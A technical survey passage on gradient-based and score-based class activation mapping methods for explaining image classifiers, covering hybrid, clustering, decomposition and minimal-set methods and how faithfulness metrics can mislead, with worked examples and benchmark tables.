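Several methods combine gradients with scores from masked images, in the hope that one will make up for the errors of the other. Liang and colleagues add gradient terms to the Score-CAM weights. The more recent Fusion-CAM, by Dekdegue and colleagues, combines finished heatmaps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM map and set its lowest 10% of values to zero.
2. Compute a Score-CAM map.
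3. Mask the photograph with each map and measure the class score relative to a black image. Add the two maps, using these scores as weights.
4. Mask the photograph with the combined map to get its score. Multiply the combined map by this score to obtain L1, and multiply the Score-CAM map by its own score to obtain L2.
5. Merge L1 and L2 at each pixel according to how similar they are.

The last step uses the similarity s = 1 − |L1 − L2|:

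L = s · max(L1, L2) + (1 − s) · (L1 + L2)/2

Dekdegue and colleagues intend the maximum to strengthen regions where the maps agree. Writing d for the difference |L1 − L2|, the formula simplifies to

L = (L1 + L2)/2 + d · (1 − d)/2

The result is the plain average plus a bonus that is zero when the maps agree completely and reaches its maximum of 1/8 at d = 1/2. The step therefore raises pixels where the maps partly disagree. Score-CAM also contributes to the final heatmap twice, through L1 and L2, so its overcounting of copies carries over.

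On ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, Fusion-CAM had the lowest average drop of the seven methods tested. Group-CAM, also tested, combines similar feature maps before masking. Union-CAM is an earlier hybrid.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 26.3% | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Score-CAM | 20.1% | 64.9 | 21.1 |
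| Group-CAM | 19.3% | 65.5 | 17.9 |
| Union-CAM | 16.3% | 65.7 | 21.1 |
| Fusion-CAM | 13.3% | 67.1 | 19.3 |

Fusion-CAM's large improvement in average drop is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the method uses masked photographs to choose its weights and average drop is also measured on masked photographs. Fusion-CAM did worse than plain Grad-CAM on deletion. Its insertion score minus its deletion score is 47.9, almost the same as Group-CAM's 47.6.

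Dekdegue and colleagues also added the steps one at a time. Adding the Grad-CAM and Score-CAM maps together gave an average drop of 18.0%, which was better than either map alone. Weighting the two maps by their scores reduced it to 15.3%, and the full method reduced it to 13.3%. Removing the lowest Grad-CAM values had little effect, since the full method without this step had an average drop of 13.7%.

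### Running times

Cai left gradient-free methods out of a benchmark of 50,000 ImageNet photographs because they were too slow. With ResNet-50, Score-CAM took over 32 hours (about 2.3 seconds per photograph), and Grad-CAM took 30 minutes (about 0.04 seconds per photograph). Two other groups measured times per photograph on ResNet-50. The number of runs below follows from ResNet-50's 2,048 feature maps and 49 positions.

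| Method | Runs per photograph | Time measured by Byun and Lee | Time measured by Dekdegue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0.016 s | 0.028 s |
| Recipro-CAM | 1 forward, 49 through the final layers | 0.014 s | not tested |
| Score-CAM | 2,049 forward | 2.04 s | 4.04 s |
| Group-CAM | 1 forward, plus 1 per group | not tested | 0.50 s |
| Fusion-CAM | about 2,053 forward, 1 backward | not tested | 4.22 s |

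A few seconds may be acceptable for explaining a single photograph, but not a whole dataset or a live video. Computing the Score-CAM map takes nearly all of Fusion-CAM's running time. Group-CAM is about eight times as fast as Score-CAM because it masks the photograph once per group of similar feature maps. *Cluster-CAM* also groups maps to run the network fewer times.

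## Merging, decomposing or selecting feature maps

Grouping similar feature maps shortens the running time and can also correct for duplicate maps being counted repeatedly in a heatmap. Some methods merge the maps in each group, while others break the layer down into a few shared patterns or discard most of its maps. Grad-CAM has little need for these methods because its weights for the copies of a feature map already add up to the original weight. Score-CAM needs them more because every extra copy brightens the region where the copies are active.

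### A layer with two near-copies

A layer with three feature maps of four cells each is enough to compare the options. Cells 1 and 2 cover a cat's body, cell 3 the background and cell 4 the head. A^1 and A^2 both respond to the body and have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The network is linear after this layer, and the weights omit the common factor 1/Z.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
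| A^1, weight 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A^2, weight 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A^3, weight 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted sum (Grad-CAM) | 8 | 7 | 0 | 8 |

In this network the weighted sum divides the logit exactly, so it shows what the heatmap should look like. A clustering method puts A^1 and A^2 in one group and replaces them with their average, (4, 3.5, 0, 0). The result then depends on the group's weight. The Score-CAM rows are calculated as if every masked photograph got the same score, and all rows are rescaled to a maximum of 1.

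| Weighting | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-CAM, no grouping (1/3 each) | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score-CAM after grouping (1/2 each) | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient weights averaged within the group | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient weights summed within the group | 1 | 0.88 | 0 | 1 |

Grouping similar feature maps before scoring them stops Score-CAM from overcounting the body. With gradient weights, the group's weight must be the sum of its members' weights, because averaging them halves the brightness of the body in the heatmap.

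### Clustering

Cluster-CAM groups the feature maps into clusters, averages each cluster, and scores the photograph masked with each average. The number of network runs depends on the number of clusters, which the user must choose. Eshghi and colleagues then combine "cognition-base" and "cognition-scissors" maps made from the clusters. This step also differs from Score-CAM, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of merging similar maps.

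*Ablation-CAM++* (Salama, Adly and Torki, 2022) applies grouping to Ablation-CAM. It clusters the feature maps, splits each cluster repeatedly to form a binary tree, and measures how the class score changes when each subgroup is removed. Pruning the tree further reduces the number of network runs.

In the saturated network min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1), removing a subgroup lowers the output only if the subgroup contains both inputs. If the method then splits that subgroup and weights each input separately, both weights are zero again.

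Salama and colleagues report that the method takes less than half the time of Ablation-CAM. They compared several clustering techniques on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, measuring average drop and average increase in confidence. The comparison can help readers choose a technique, but it does not separate the benefit of handling substitutes from the effect of testing coarser groups.

Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, keep the Grad-CAM weights and add them up within each cluster C:

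w_C = Σ_k∈C w_k

A_C = (1/w_C) · Σ_k∈C w_k · A^k

Multiplying the two gives back Σ w_k · A^k, so the cluster maps together reproduce the Grad-CAM sum. Clustering therefore changes only the presentation, and any saturation in the Grad-CAM weights remains. For a photograph of a church, a viewer can see separate maps for the steeple and the roof, each with its own weight.

Adding up the clusters recovers Grad-CAM exactly only if the method keeps every feature map. Bianchi and colleagues discard maps with zero or negative weights, then those with small positive weights, and finally clusters with a low total weight. In the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16, an average of 14.6% of the maps survived, and these carried 78.4% of the weight. The sum of the surviving clusters is therefore a version of Grad-CAM without negative evidence. The threshold on single maps can also discard evidence that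 is spread over many redundant maps.

They choose the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares each map's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. They suggest about 3 to 8 clusters, so that people can understand the result. Before clustering, they compress the maps with principal component analysis and t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The arrangement can differ between runs, so the clustering is worth repeating with another random seed.

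For their main evaluation, they trained VGG-16 on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, and asked 165 people to rate explanations on a seven-point scale. Their method scored 5.82 for informativeness and Grad-CAM scored 5.02. The two did not differ significantly on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. The ratings do not measure faithfulness, and they do not isolate the effect of clustering because the explanations also included text labels and maps from several layers.

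Bianchi and colleagues avoid density-based clustering because it removes maps without close neighbours as noise, and such a map may be the only one that carries a particular piece of evidence. *CF-CAM* (2025), by contrast, groups channels by density and combines the grouping with gradient-based weights, in a hierarchy intended to preserve discriminative features while reducing noise.

### When similar maps have opposite weights

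The example worked because A^1 and A^2 both supported the class. As VGG-16's button channels showed, similar maps can also have opposite effects. If the weights of A^1 and A^2 are 2 and −2, their correct joint contribution is

2·A^1 − 2·A^2 = (0, 2, 0, 0)

Only cell 2 should be bright. Discarding the negative map leaves (8, 8, 0, 0), which shows the whole body as strong evidence. Averaging the maps and giving the average their summed weight, which is zero, removes the body completely. Bianchi and colleagues' formula is undefined here because it divides by the summed weight.

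A safer rule is to merge two maps only if their weights have the same sign as each other for the predicted class, and also for its closest rival. Comparing the heatmap before and after merging is a sensible check, because it should hardly change if the maps are true copies and their weights are added correctly.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) allows a feature map to belong partly to several patterns, whereas clustering assigns it to a single group. SVD takes a table with one row per feature map and one column per cell, and writes each row as a sum of shared spatial patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient specific to that map. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them cell by cell and adding the products gives zero. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures the size of its contribution to the table.

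*Eigen-CAM* (2020) criticises gradient-based weights for ignoring redundancy among the features. Its method displays only the largest pattern in the raw feature maps and doesn't use a class score, so it produces the same heatmap for "cat" and "dog".

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Decom-CAM*, bring the class into the decomposition:

1. Multiply every activation by its own gradient.
2. Apply SVD to the results and keep the p largest patterns.
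3. Enlarge each pattern to the size of the photograph and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.
4. Keep the photograph sharp where the pattern is bright, and blur it elsewhere. Run the network on it and subtract the score of a completely blurred copy.
5. Turn these differences into weights with a softmax, and add up the weighted patterns.

The revised version in *DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each map by its average gradient, as Grad-CAM does. Before the SVD, it keeps only the P channels with the largest gradients, and afterwards it keeps Q patterns.

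In the example, the weighted maps are (4, 4, 0, 0), (4, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 8). SVD gives three patterns:

| What the pattern captures | Singular value | Cells 1 to 4 | Rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 8.00 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| What A^1 and A^2 share | 7.53 | 5.65, 4.98, 0, 0 | 1, 0.88, 0, 0 |
| Difference between A^1 and A^2 | 0.53 | −0.35, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0.47, 0.47 |

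The head and shared body patterns account for 99.8% of the table's sum of squares. Adding them with equal weights and rescaling gives (1, 0.88, 0, 1), which matches the Grad-CAM map. Including the difference pattern as well gives (0.53, 1, 0.25, 0.78). This heatmap peaks in the wrong cell and highlights the background, because step 3 stretches a tiny difference to full brightness.

The softmax in step 5 may not correct this. Yang and colleagues tested their methods on CLIP, which matches images with text using cosine similarity as the score. If the software doesn't rescale that similarity before the softmax, a score 0.1 higher than another gets a weight only 11% larger.

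SVD also does not determine the sign of each pattern. The shared body pattern could equally come out as (−5.65, −4.98, 0, 0), which rescales to (0, 0.12, 1, 1) and highlights everything except the body. The software therefore has to set the sign, for example by making the sum of the cells positive.

The number of copies affects which patterns are kept. Splitting a feature map into m equal copies, as in the earlier test, divides the singular value of its gradient-weighted pattern by √m. With 16 copies, the value falls to a quarter of the original, so the pattern may no longer be among the Q largest. In the raw feature maps, the same split multiplies the singular value by √m, so Eigen-CAM tends to favour features that have many copies.

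### What the Decom-CAM experiments measured

Both papers by Yang and colleagues report the same faithfulness figures to two decimals but name the dataset and the measures differently. The figures come from 10,000 photographs and the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The running times are from the 2024 paper, which used P = 100 and Q = 10.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Time relative to Grad-CAM |
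|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 47.56 | 12.80 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 48.18 | 11.71 | 1.2 |
| Score-CAM | 44.54 | 15.13 | 306 |
| Decom-CAM / DecomCAM | 52.67 | 12.87 | 1.2 |

The decomposition improved the insertion score by about 5 points over Grad-CAM with little extra computation, but did not improve deletion. The method differs from Grad-CAM in both its patterns and how it scores them, and the table has no variant with only one of these changes, so the gain cannot be attributed to removing redundancy. The differences in insertion score between methods also shrank towards zero for the classes that CLIP recognised most accurately.

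Yang and colleagues' test of how well the heatmaps locate objects in ImageNetV2 comes closer to isolating the effect of the decomposition. They set Q to 1, and a softmax over one score always gives a weight of 1, so the scoring step had no effect. With a larger CLIP network, ResNet-50×4, DecomCAM reached a box accuracy of 57.0%, compared with 46.2% for Grad-CAM++ and 41.7% for Eigen-CAM. With the still larger ResNet-50×16, its lead over Grad-CAM++ shrank to 2.3 points.

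EigenGradCAM, which also displays the largest pattern of gradient-weighted maps, reached only 2.4% on ResNet-50×4. Details such as the choice of channels or the sign of the pattern may therefore matter more than the use of SVD.

Yang and colleagues also varied the settings by dataset. They used P = 500 and Q = 1 for ImageNetV2, which has one main object per photograph, and P = 500 and Q = 20 for COCO, which has several. For locating parts of objects, they used P = 1,000 and Q = 10. Someone explaining a new photograph may not know which setting fits. Yang and colleagues saw more noise from the third pattern onwards, so it is best to inspect the patterns separately before adding them up.

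### Gram-Schmidt components

The Gram-Schmidt procedure makes a series of vectors orthogonal by subtracting from each new vector whatever it shares with the earlier ones. Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues (2025), in *GFR-CAM*, use it to produce several heatmaps for one photograph:

1. Find the combination of channels ν with the largest variance across the cells, νᵀΣν, where Σ holds the average product of every pair of channels.
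2. Display this combination of feature maps as a heatmap.
3. Subtract what it explains from the feature maps and recompute Σ.
4. Repeat until the largest remaining variance is at most ε².

For the example's three unweighted maps, the variances are 14.2 for the body, 4 for the head and 0.07 for the difference between the near-copies. Any ε between 0.27 and 2 gives two heatmaps, one for the body and one for the head. The near-copy doubles the body's variance from about 7 to 14, but the body would come first even as a single merged map because it covers two cells. As with Eigen-CAM, the class does not affect the heatmaps.

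Safavigerdini and colleagues argue that later principal components are often noise, whereas later Gram-Schmidt components are meaningful. However, if the Gram-Schmidt procedure subtracts only linear projections, as in their main formula, it produces the principal components themselves, because the largest component left after each subtraction is the next principal component. The results can differ only if the procedure also subtracts nonlinear functions of earlier components, such as their products. *Gram-Schmidt Methods for Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Selection* (2023), which presents the underlying algorithm, takes these functions as an input, so the user has to choose both them and ε.

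Orthogonal heatmaps do not necessarily show separate objects. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the largest pattern can be written without negative values. Any later pattern that overlaps with it must have negative values somewhere to be orthogonal to it. Such a pattern shows a contrast between regions, and rescaling it to the range 0 to 1 gives inactive cells a medium brightness.

On ResNet-50 and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the average drop was 11.2% for GFR-CAM and 12.7% for Grad-CAM. Deleting the highlighted region lowered confidence by 45.6% for GFR-CAM and 44.2% for Grad-CAM. These figures evaluate only the first heatmap, which Safavigerdini and colleagues call analogous to Eigen-CAM's, so they don't measure the benefit of the later components. The table also lists a combined ADCC score of 20.27 for GFR-CAM, but applying the paper's formula to the other values in that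 row gives about 82. On the transformer Swin, GFR-CAM's average drop was 72.4%, worse than Grad-CAM's 57.8%.

### Selecting channels by their gradients

gScoreCAM combines a quick selection with Score-CAM's weighting. It keeps the channels with the largest gradients, masks the photograph with each of them, and uses the resulting scores as weights. Eshghi and colleagues report that this made Score-CAM about eight times as fast on CLIP while still locating objects well on COCO. The experiment shows that many channels are unnecessary for this purpose, but the discarded channels may have been irrelevant rather than redundant.

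Selecting feature maps by gradient reintroduces the saturation problem. For min(1, i1 + i2) at (1, 1), both gradients are zero, so any other channel with a positive gradient ranks above the two inputs. Once the method has discarded them, no later scoring step can recover them. DecomCAM's choice of P channels has the same weakness, and multiplying activations by gradients before the SVD also sets the saturated evidence to zero.

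Copies of a feature map make channel selection less reliable even without saturation, because they split the original map's gradient between them and may all miss the cutoff. If they pass it, gScoreCAM's softmax can still overcount them. Selecting more channels until the heatmap stops changing helps detect copies that fell just below the cutoff, but makes the method slower.

### Searching for a minimal set

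DD-CAM, by Khadka and colleagues, looks for a small set of feature maps that is enough to preserve the predicted class. It adapts delta debugging, a technique that programmers use to shrink an input that crashes a program to the parts that cause the crash. For a network with hidden ReLU layers before the logits, the search works as follows:

1. Split the feature maps into two groups.
2. Set one group to zero and run the remaining layers. If the predicted class stays the same, discard the group and start again with the rest.
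3. If neither group can go, divide the maps into smaller groups, down to single maps if necessary.
4. Stop when removing any single remaining map would change the prediction.

Khadka and colleagues call the result a 1-minimal set, which need not be the smallest possible set. Each map's weight is the drop in the logit when that map is removed from the set, divided by the sum of all such drops. With M feature maps, the search takes on the order of M·log M tests in favourable cases and up to M² in the worst case.

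For networks with a linear ending, DD-CAM tests each map only once, in sequence. Khadka and colleagues state that this gives the same guarantee, but the guarantee can fail when some maps favour a rival class. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 1.5 logits before any feature maps are counted. Relative to "dog", the map for ears adds 1 to the "cat" score, the map for a long muzzle subtracts 2 and the map for stripes adds 3, so "cat" wins by 0.5.

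| Map tested | Lead of "cat" without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | −0.5 | Keep |
| Muzzle | 2.5 | Discard |
| Stripes (muzzle already gone) | −0.5 | Keep |

The search returns ears and stripes, but stripes alone would give "cat" a lead of 1.5. The ears were necessary only while the muzzle counted against the class. Repeating the pass until it can remove nothing more fixes this.

A minimal set also leaves out unique evidence if the class would still have the highest score without it. The larger the gap between that score and those of the other classes, the more evidence the search can discard. DD-CAM therefore shows what is enough for the decision, which can be much less than what contributed to the score.

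Khadka and colleagues tested DD-CAM on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the average drop for three networks with linear endings (ResNet-50, EfficientNet-B0 and Inception-v3) and three VGG networks with hidden ReLU layers.

| Method | Average drop, linear endings | Average drop, VGG networks |
|---|---|---|
| DD-CAM | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.3% | 19.1% |
| Score-CAM | 16.5% | 16.8% |
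| Ablation-CAM | 19.2% | 24.1% |

DD-CAM took about 64 times as long as Grad-CAM on the networks with linear endings and 166 times as long on the VGG networks. The comparison with Ablation-CAM on networks with linear endings comes closest to isolating the effect of selecting maps. In these networks, removing a map changes the logit by the same amount whichever other maps are present, so both methods give the selected maps the same relative weights. Discarding the other maps therefore probably explains most of the improvement from Ablation-CAM's 19.2% to DD-CAM's 13.9%. But Grad-CAM reached 15.3% while keeping every map, and DD-CAM discards maps with negative or weak evidence as well as duplicates.

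A separate test on 1,000 chest X-rays with DenseNet-121 measured localisation, not faithfulness. DD-CAM's heatmaps had an overlap of 0.263 with the regions radiologists had marked (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 0.181 for Recipro-CAM and 0.060 for Grad-CAM.

### Several minimal sets for one decision

One decision can have several minimal sets. Suppose ears, whiskers and a tail each add 2 to the logit for "cat", and the closest rival has a logit of 3. Any two of the three features are enough, so there are three minimal sets:

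- ears and whiskers
- ears and tail
- whiskers and tail

DD-CAM returns only one of them. If it tests the ears first, it discards them and keeps the whiskers and the tail, although all three features contribute equally. Reordering the channels would therefore change the heatmap without changing the network's function. Here the choice removes a whole part of the animal from the heatmap, whereas it would hardly affect where the heatmap is bright if the alternatives were copies active in the same cells.

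Running the search in several random orders reveals the alternative sets. In this example, each feature would appear in about two thirds of the sets. A map of these frequencies would show all three parts of the cat, and displaying two or three of the sets side by side would show that the network can do without any one part.

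## Testing whether a remedy made the heatmap more faithful

A remedy can make a heatmap cleaner, smoother or larger without making it more faithful to the network. Nobody knows the correct attribution for an ordinary photograph, so most tests alter the photograph according to the heatmap and measure how the class score changes.

### The usual measures

Deletion and insertion curves record the class probability as the software removes or restores pixels, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest. This ranking is the only information they use from the heatmap. A good heatmap has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

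Suppose a photograph has four equal regions (ears, tail, grass and sky), and a network gives "cat" a probability of 1 if the ears or the tail is visible and 0 otherwise. The table shows the curves for three rankings, with straight lines joining the points.

| Ranking | Probability after deleting 0 to 4 regions | Deletion area | Probability after inserting 0 to 4 regions | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
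| Ears, tail, grass, sky | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.375 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Ears, grass, sky, tail | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 |
| Grass, ears, sky, tail | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.875 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.625 |

The second ranking misses the tail, but its insertion area is as large as that of the first because the ears alone are enough to produce a high class score. Only deletion reveals the mistake, though it cannot distinguish the second ranking from the third, which puts the grass first.

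Average drop uses the heatmap's values as well as its ranking. The software rescales the heatmap H to run from 0 to 1 and multiplies the photograph by it. With p for the class's probability on the full photograph and o for its probability on the masked one, the measure is

average drop = average over images of 100 · max(0, p − o) / p

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the drop is 25%. If it rises to 0.9, the drop is zero. A second measure, increase in confidence, is the percentage of images whose probability rises. A third measure, average drop in deletion, multiplies the photograph by 1 − H instead, which hides the bright regions, so a large drop is good.

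Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, showed that a useless heatmap can score well. Their "Fake-CAM" is 1 everywhere except in the top left pixel, so masking a photograph with it changes only that pixel. On ResNet-50, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.38% and an increase in confidence of 47.5%. Both were better than the scores of Score-CAM, the best real method they tested (8.61% and 46.0%). Masking with 1 − H blackens every pixel but one, so Fake-CAM would also score well on average drop in deletion.

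Their remedy is a composite score, ADCC, which combines average drop with two further properties. Coherency is the correlation between the heatmap and a second heatmap computed from the masked photograph, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the heatmap's mean brightness. With all three written as fractions, the score is their harmonic mean:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop) )

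For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, Cai measured a coherency of 0.975, a complexity of 0.388 and an average drop of 0.187. The ADCC is therefore 3/(1.026 + 1.635 + 1.230) = 0.771, or 77.1%. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero.

A different fake heatmap could still score well, such as a fixed disc in the middle of every image that covers a quarter of it. The disc never changes, so its coherency is 1. If the average drop were 30%, which is plausible for photographs with a central object, the ADCC would be 79.7. That is higher than Grad-CAM's score, even though the disc does not depend on the network.

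### Outlining the object

Many papers measure how well a heatmap overlaps with a box or outline that people have drawn around the object. This test suits heatmaps meant as rough labels for training a segmentation network, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because the network may have used only part of the object, or something else. For example, a faithful heatmap for the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow would highlight the snow, and would score badly against an outline of the animal.

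In an example from Cai, ResNet-18 misclassified a tiger shark as a hammerhead. The Grad-CAM map for "hammerhead" highlighted only the tail, which suggests that the tail's shape caused the mistake. A map that neatly covered the whole shark would hide this clue. For the same reason, Cai explains the network's predicted class rather than the correct label.

Explaining a class that is not in the picture can reveal whether a method merely finds objects. Cai uses a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer and generates heatmaps for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that ResNet-18 ranked as the least likely class. A faithful method should not highlight the animals. Cai concludes that Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and similar methods, which keep only positive gradients or positive products, tend to find the foreground whatever the class, and are better at locating objects than at explaining decisions.

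Grids of photographs are a compromise between the two goals. The grid pointing game combines several photographs of different classes into one image and measures how much of the heatmap for a class falls in that class's cell. Rao, Böhle and Schiele point out in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* that a network may use evidence from another cell. In their example, two breeds of dog were in opposite corners, and features of one dog affected the score for the other. A heatmap that highlights both dogs loses points even if it correctly shows what the network used.

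### A comparison of 12 networks

Cai's benchmark covers all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, eight convolutional networks and four Swin transformers. It includes a control that few papers use, a heatmap with random channel weights between −1 and 1. All methods explain the ReST score, which combines the logit with the logarithm of the probability. The table shows results for the feature maps just before the pooling step.

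| Method | ResNet-18: average drop | ADCC | ResNet-50: average drop | ADCC | VGG-16: average drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 71.15% | 45.36 | 67.35% | 48.77 | 72.39% | 46.40 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.86% | 75.34 | 14.27% | 77.20 | 22.44% | 79.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.73% | 77.10 | 13.84% | 78.64 | 22.67% | 78.14 |
| ShapleyCAM | 18.71% | 77.22 | 13.85% | 78.77 | 22.68% | 78.25 |

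The control shows that channel weights matter a great deal. On ResNet-18, replacing random weights with Grad-CAM's lowers the average drop by 52.42 percentage points. Adding ShapleyCAM's second derivative lowers the drop by only another 0.02 points, and raises it by 0.01 on the other two networks. The gain in ADCC is more consistent but also small, at about 0.1 points. On ResNet-18, about 70% of that gain comes from slightly lower complexity and only about 5% from the average drop, so the main change is a slightly smaller bright area.

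Such a small gain does not show that saturation is harmless at the last layer, because the logit gradient of a ResNet has no saturation to correct there and ShapleyCAM cannot correct saturation in VGG-16's hidden ReLUs. To test a remedy for such saturation, the benchmark would need to include a path average or a method based on DeepLIFT, and to use VGG-16 or an earlier layer.

Taking the feature maps from a different point in the network changed the results far more than switching between good methods. Cai repeated the test with the output of the last convolutional layer before the activation function. On VGG-16, the average drop of Grad-CAM++ rose from 22.44% to 67.26%. That of XGrad-CAM rose from 20.42% to 77.24%, worse than the 74.95% for random weights at that layer. The values before a ReLU include negative values that the network then discards, so a heatmap made from them can contain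 patterns that never reach the class score.

This may explain why published figures for the same method differ so widely. Poppi and colleagues applied each method to the last convolutional layer and found an average drop of 66.42% for Grad-CAM on VGG-16, about three times Cai's 22.67%. If a paper's table compares one of these figures with a figure for a new method computed at the other place in the network, it could show a large improvement that has nothing to do with the new method.

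The random control also helps show when methods fail. When Cai took the activations of the Swin transformers from a normalisation layer inside the last block, most CAM methods scored no better than random weights on ADCC, increase in confidence and average drop in deletion. Only two methods, both of which discard negative products, did better, and Cai distrusts their success because these methods tend to highlight the foreground.

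### How these tests can mislead

Blacking out pixels in a deletion test produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in the class score may come from the lost evidence or from the strangeness of the image. Cai and colleagues cite a further problem that Wang and Wang found in 2024. Searching directly for the deletion order that changes the class score most yields an order that does extremely well on the test without describing how the network treats the original image. A better deletion curve therefore does not always mean a better explanation.

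The value used to replace deleted pixels also affects the scores. Integrated gradients measures each pixel's contribution relative to a baseline, so filling deleted pixels with that baseline tests what the method measures, but it also gives the method an advantage over one with a different baseline. Split IG's scores, for instance, came from a test that used the same grey as the baseline and the replacement value. Filling with another value removes the advantage but no longer tests contributions relative to the method's own baseline. Comparing methods under several replacement values shows whether their ranking depends on this choice.

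If a heatmap outlines a bird perfectly, deleting the highlighted pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a network might still recognise the bird by the hole's shape.

Redundant evidence makes a correct heatmap look wrong. In the four-region example, deleting only the quarter of the image with the highest heatmap values removes the ears, but the probability stays at 1. It also stays at 1 when the heatmap highlights the grass. Deleting more of the image until both sufficient regions are gone solves the problem here, but a real photograph may be badly damaged by then.

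Most of these measures use probabilities, so the test itself can saturate. Suppose masking lowers a class's lead over its only rival by 5 logits. If the lead was 10, the probability falls by only 0.7%. If it was 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.05, a drop of 95%. The average drop over a set of images therefore depends heavily on how confident the network was initially. Also measuring the change in log-odds avoids this problem.

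Some methods also use the quantity that the test measures. Score-CAM and Fusion-CAM, for example, compute their weights from masked photographs, so a good average drop is weak evidence that they handle redundant feature maps correctly.

### Smoothing

Blurring a heatmap is an easy way to raise some scores. Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to integrated gradients on image grids of 448×448 pixels. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, the blurred pixel maps for VGG11 scored higher in the grid pointing game than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to do well and badly on the same images.

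Although the blur improved localisation, it also spread some credit across the borders between cells. In a second test, the neighbouring cells could not have affected the score, so any credit they received was certainly wrong. Performance on this test fell slightly.

One argument for moderate blurring is that adding up gradient times input over a region gives the region's total contribution at the local slope, while the positive and negative speckle cancels. This works only if the signs are meaningful. Rao and colleagues found that blurring gradient times input helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which recentres the activations and so changes their signs.

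Mehrpanah and colleagues try to measure the trade-off between a simple heatmap and a faithful one. They split each map into spatial frequencies, where slow changes across the image have low frequencies and fine grain has high ones. The expected frequency is the average of these, weighted by their strength:

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω

A heatmap's expected frequency is the average of its spatial frequencies, weighted by the share of the map's power at each one. The "explanation gap" of a method is the difference between its expected frequency and that of the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, the expected frequency was 0.263 in the paper's units for the plain gradient and 0.133 for Grad-CAM, a gap of 0.130, which was the largest of the methods tested. The gap for integrated gradients was 0.010.

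These numbers confirm that Grad-CAM's map is much smoother than the pixel gradient, as expected from a 7×7 grid enlarged to the size of the image. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, even where it has saturated and misses the evidence entirely, so a method that correctly restores that evidence could only score worse. Moving a heatmap from the cat to the sky also leaves the gap unchanged, because the heatmap's frequencies don't depend on its position.

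Mehrpanah and colleagues got a more useful result by training networks with a rounded ReLU. In a smaller convolutional network, this change lowered the expected frequency of the plain gradient from 0.390 to 0.202 and Grad-CAM's gap from 0.097 to 0.025. It is an option only while the classifier is still being designed.

### Evidence that cannot have influenced the score

The surest way to catch an unfaithful heatmap is to test it on a case where the answer is known. Rao and colleagues did this in a test called DiFull. They arranged four photographs in a grid, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately, and gave each its own classification head, so the score for the top left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They chose a bottom right photograph of the same class as the top left one to detect methods that simply highlight class-related features.

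Gradient times input and integrated gradients passed almost perfectly, because the gradient is exactly zero in the disconnected photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the class. If the head averages its own Z cells and applies a linear layer, the gradient for feature map k is w_k/Z in the connected quarter and zero in the other three. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over the whole grid and applies the resulting channel weight, w_k/(4Z), everywhere. Two photographs of the class with equally strong activations therefore get equal brightness, although only one affects the score. LayerCAM avoids this error because it multiplies each activation by its own gradient.

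Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found the same fault in a single trained network. They built a variant of VGG-16 whose first fully connected layer has zero weights for the bottom nine of the 14 rows of cells. Neighbouring cells still receive some information from below, so only a band 54 pixels high, or 24% of the image, cannot influence the output. The network is still a realistic classifier, with a top-1 accuracy of 66.5% on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

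They then made images with two objects of the same class, one above the other. To measure how much of each heatmap lay in the hidden band, they divided the norm of the heatmap inside the band by the norm of the whole heatmap. The table gives averages for images made by combining pairs of ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Norm in the hidden band, relative to the whole map |
|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% |
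| Score-CAM | 19.9% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% |
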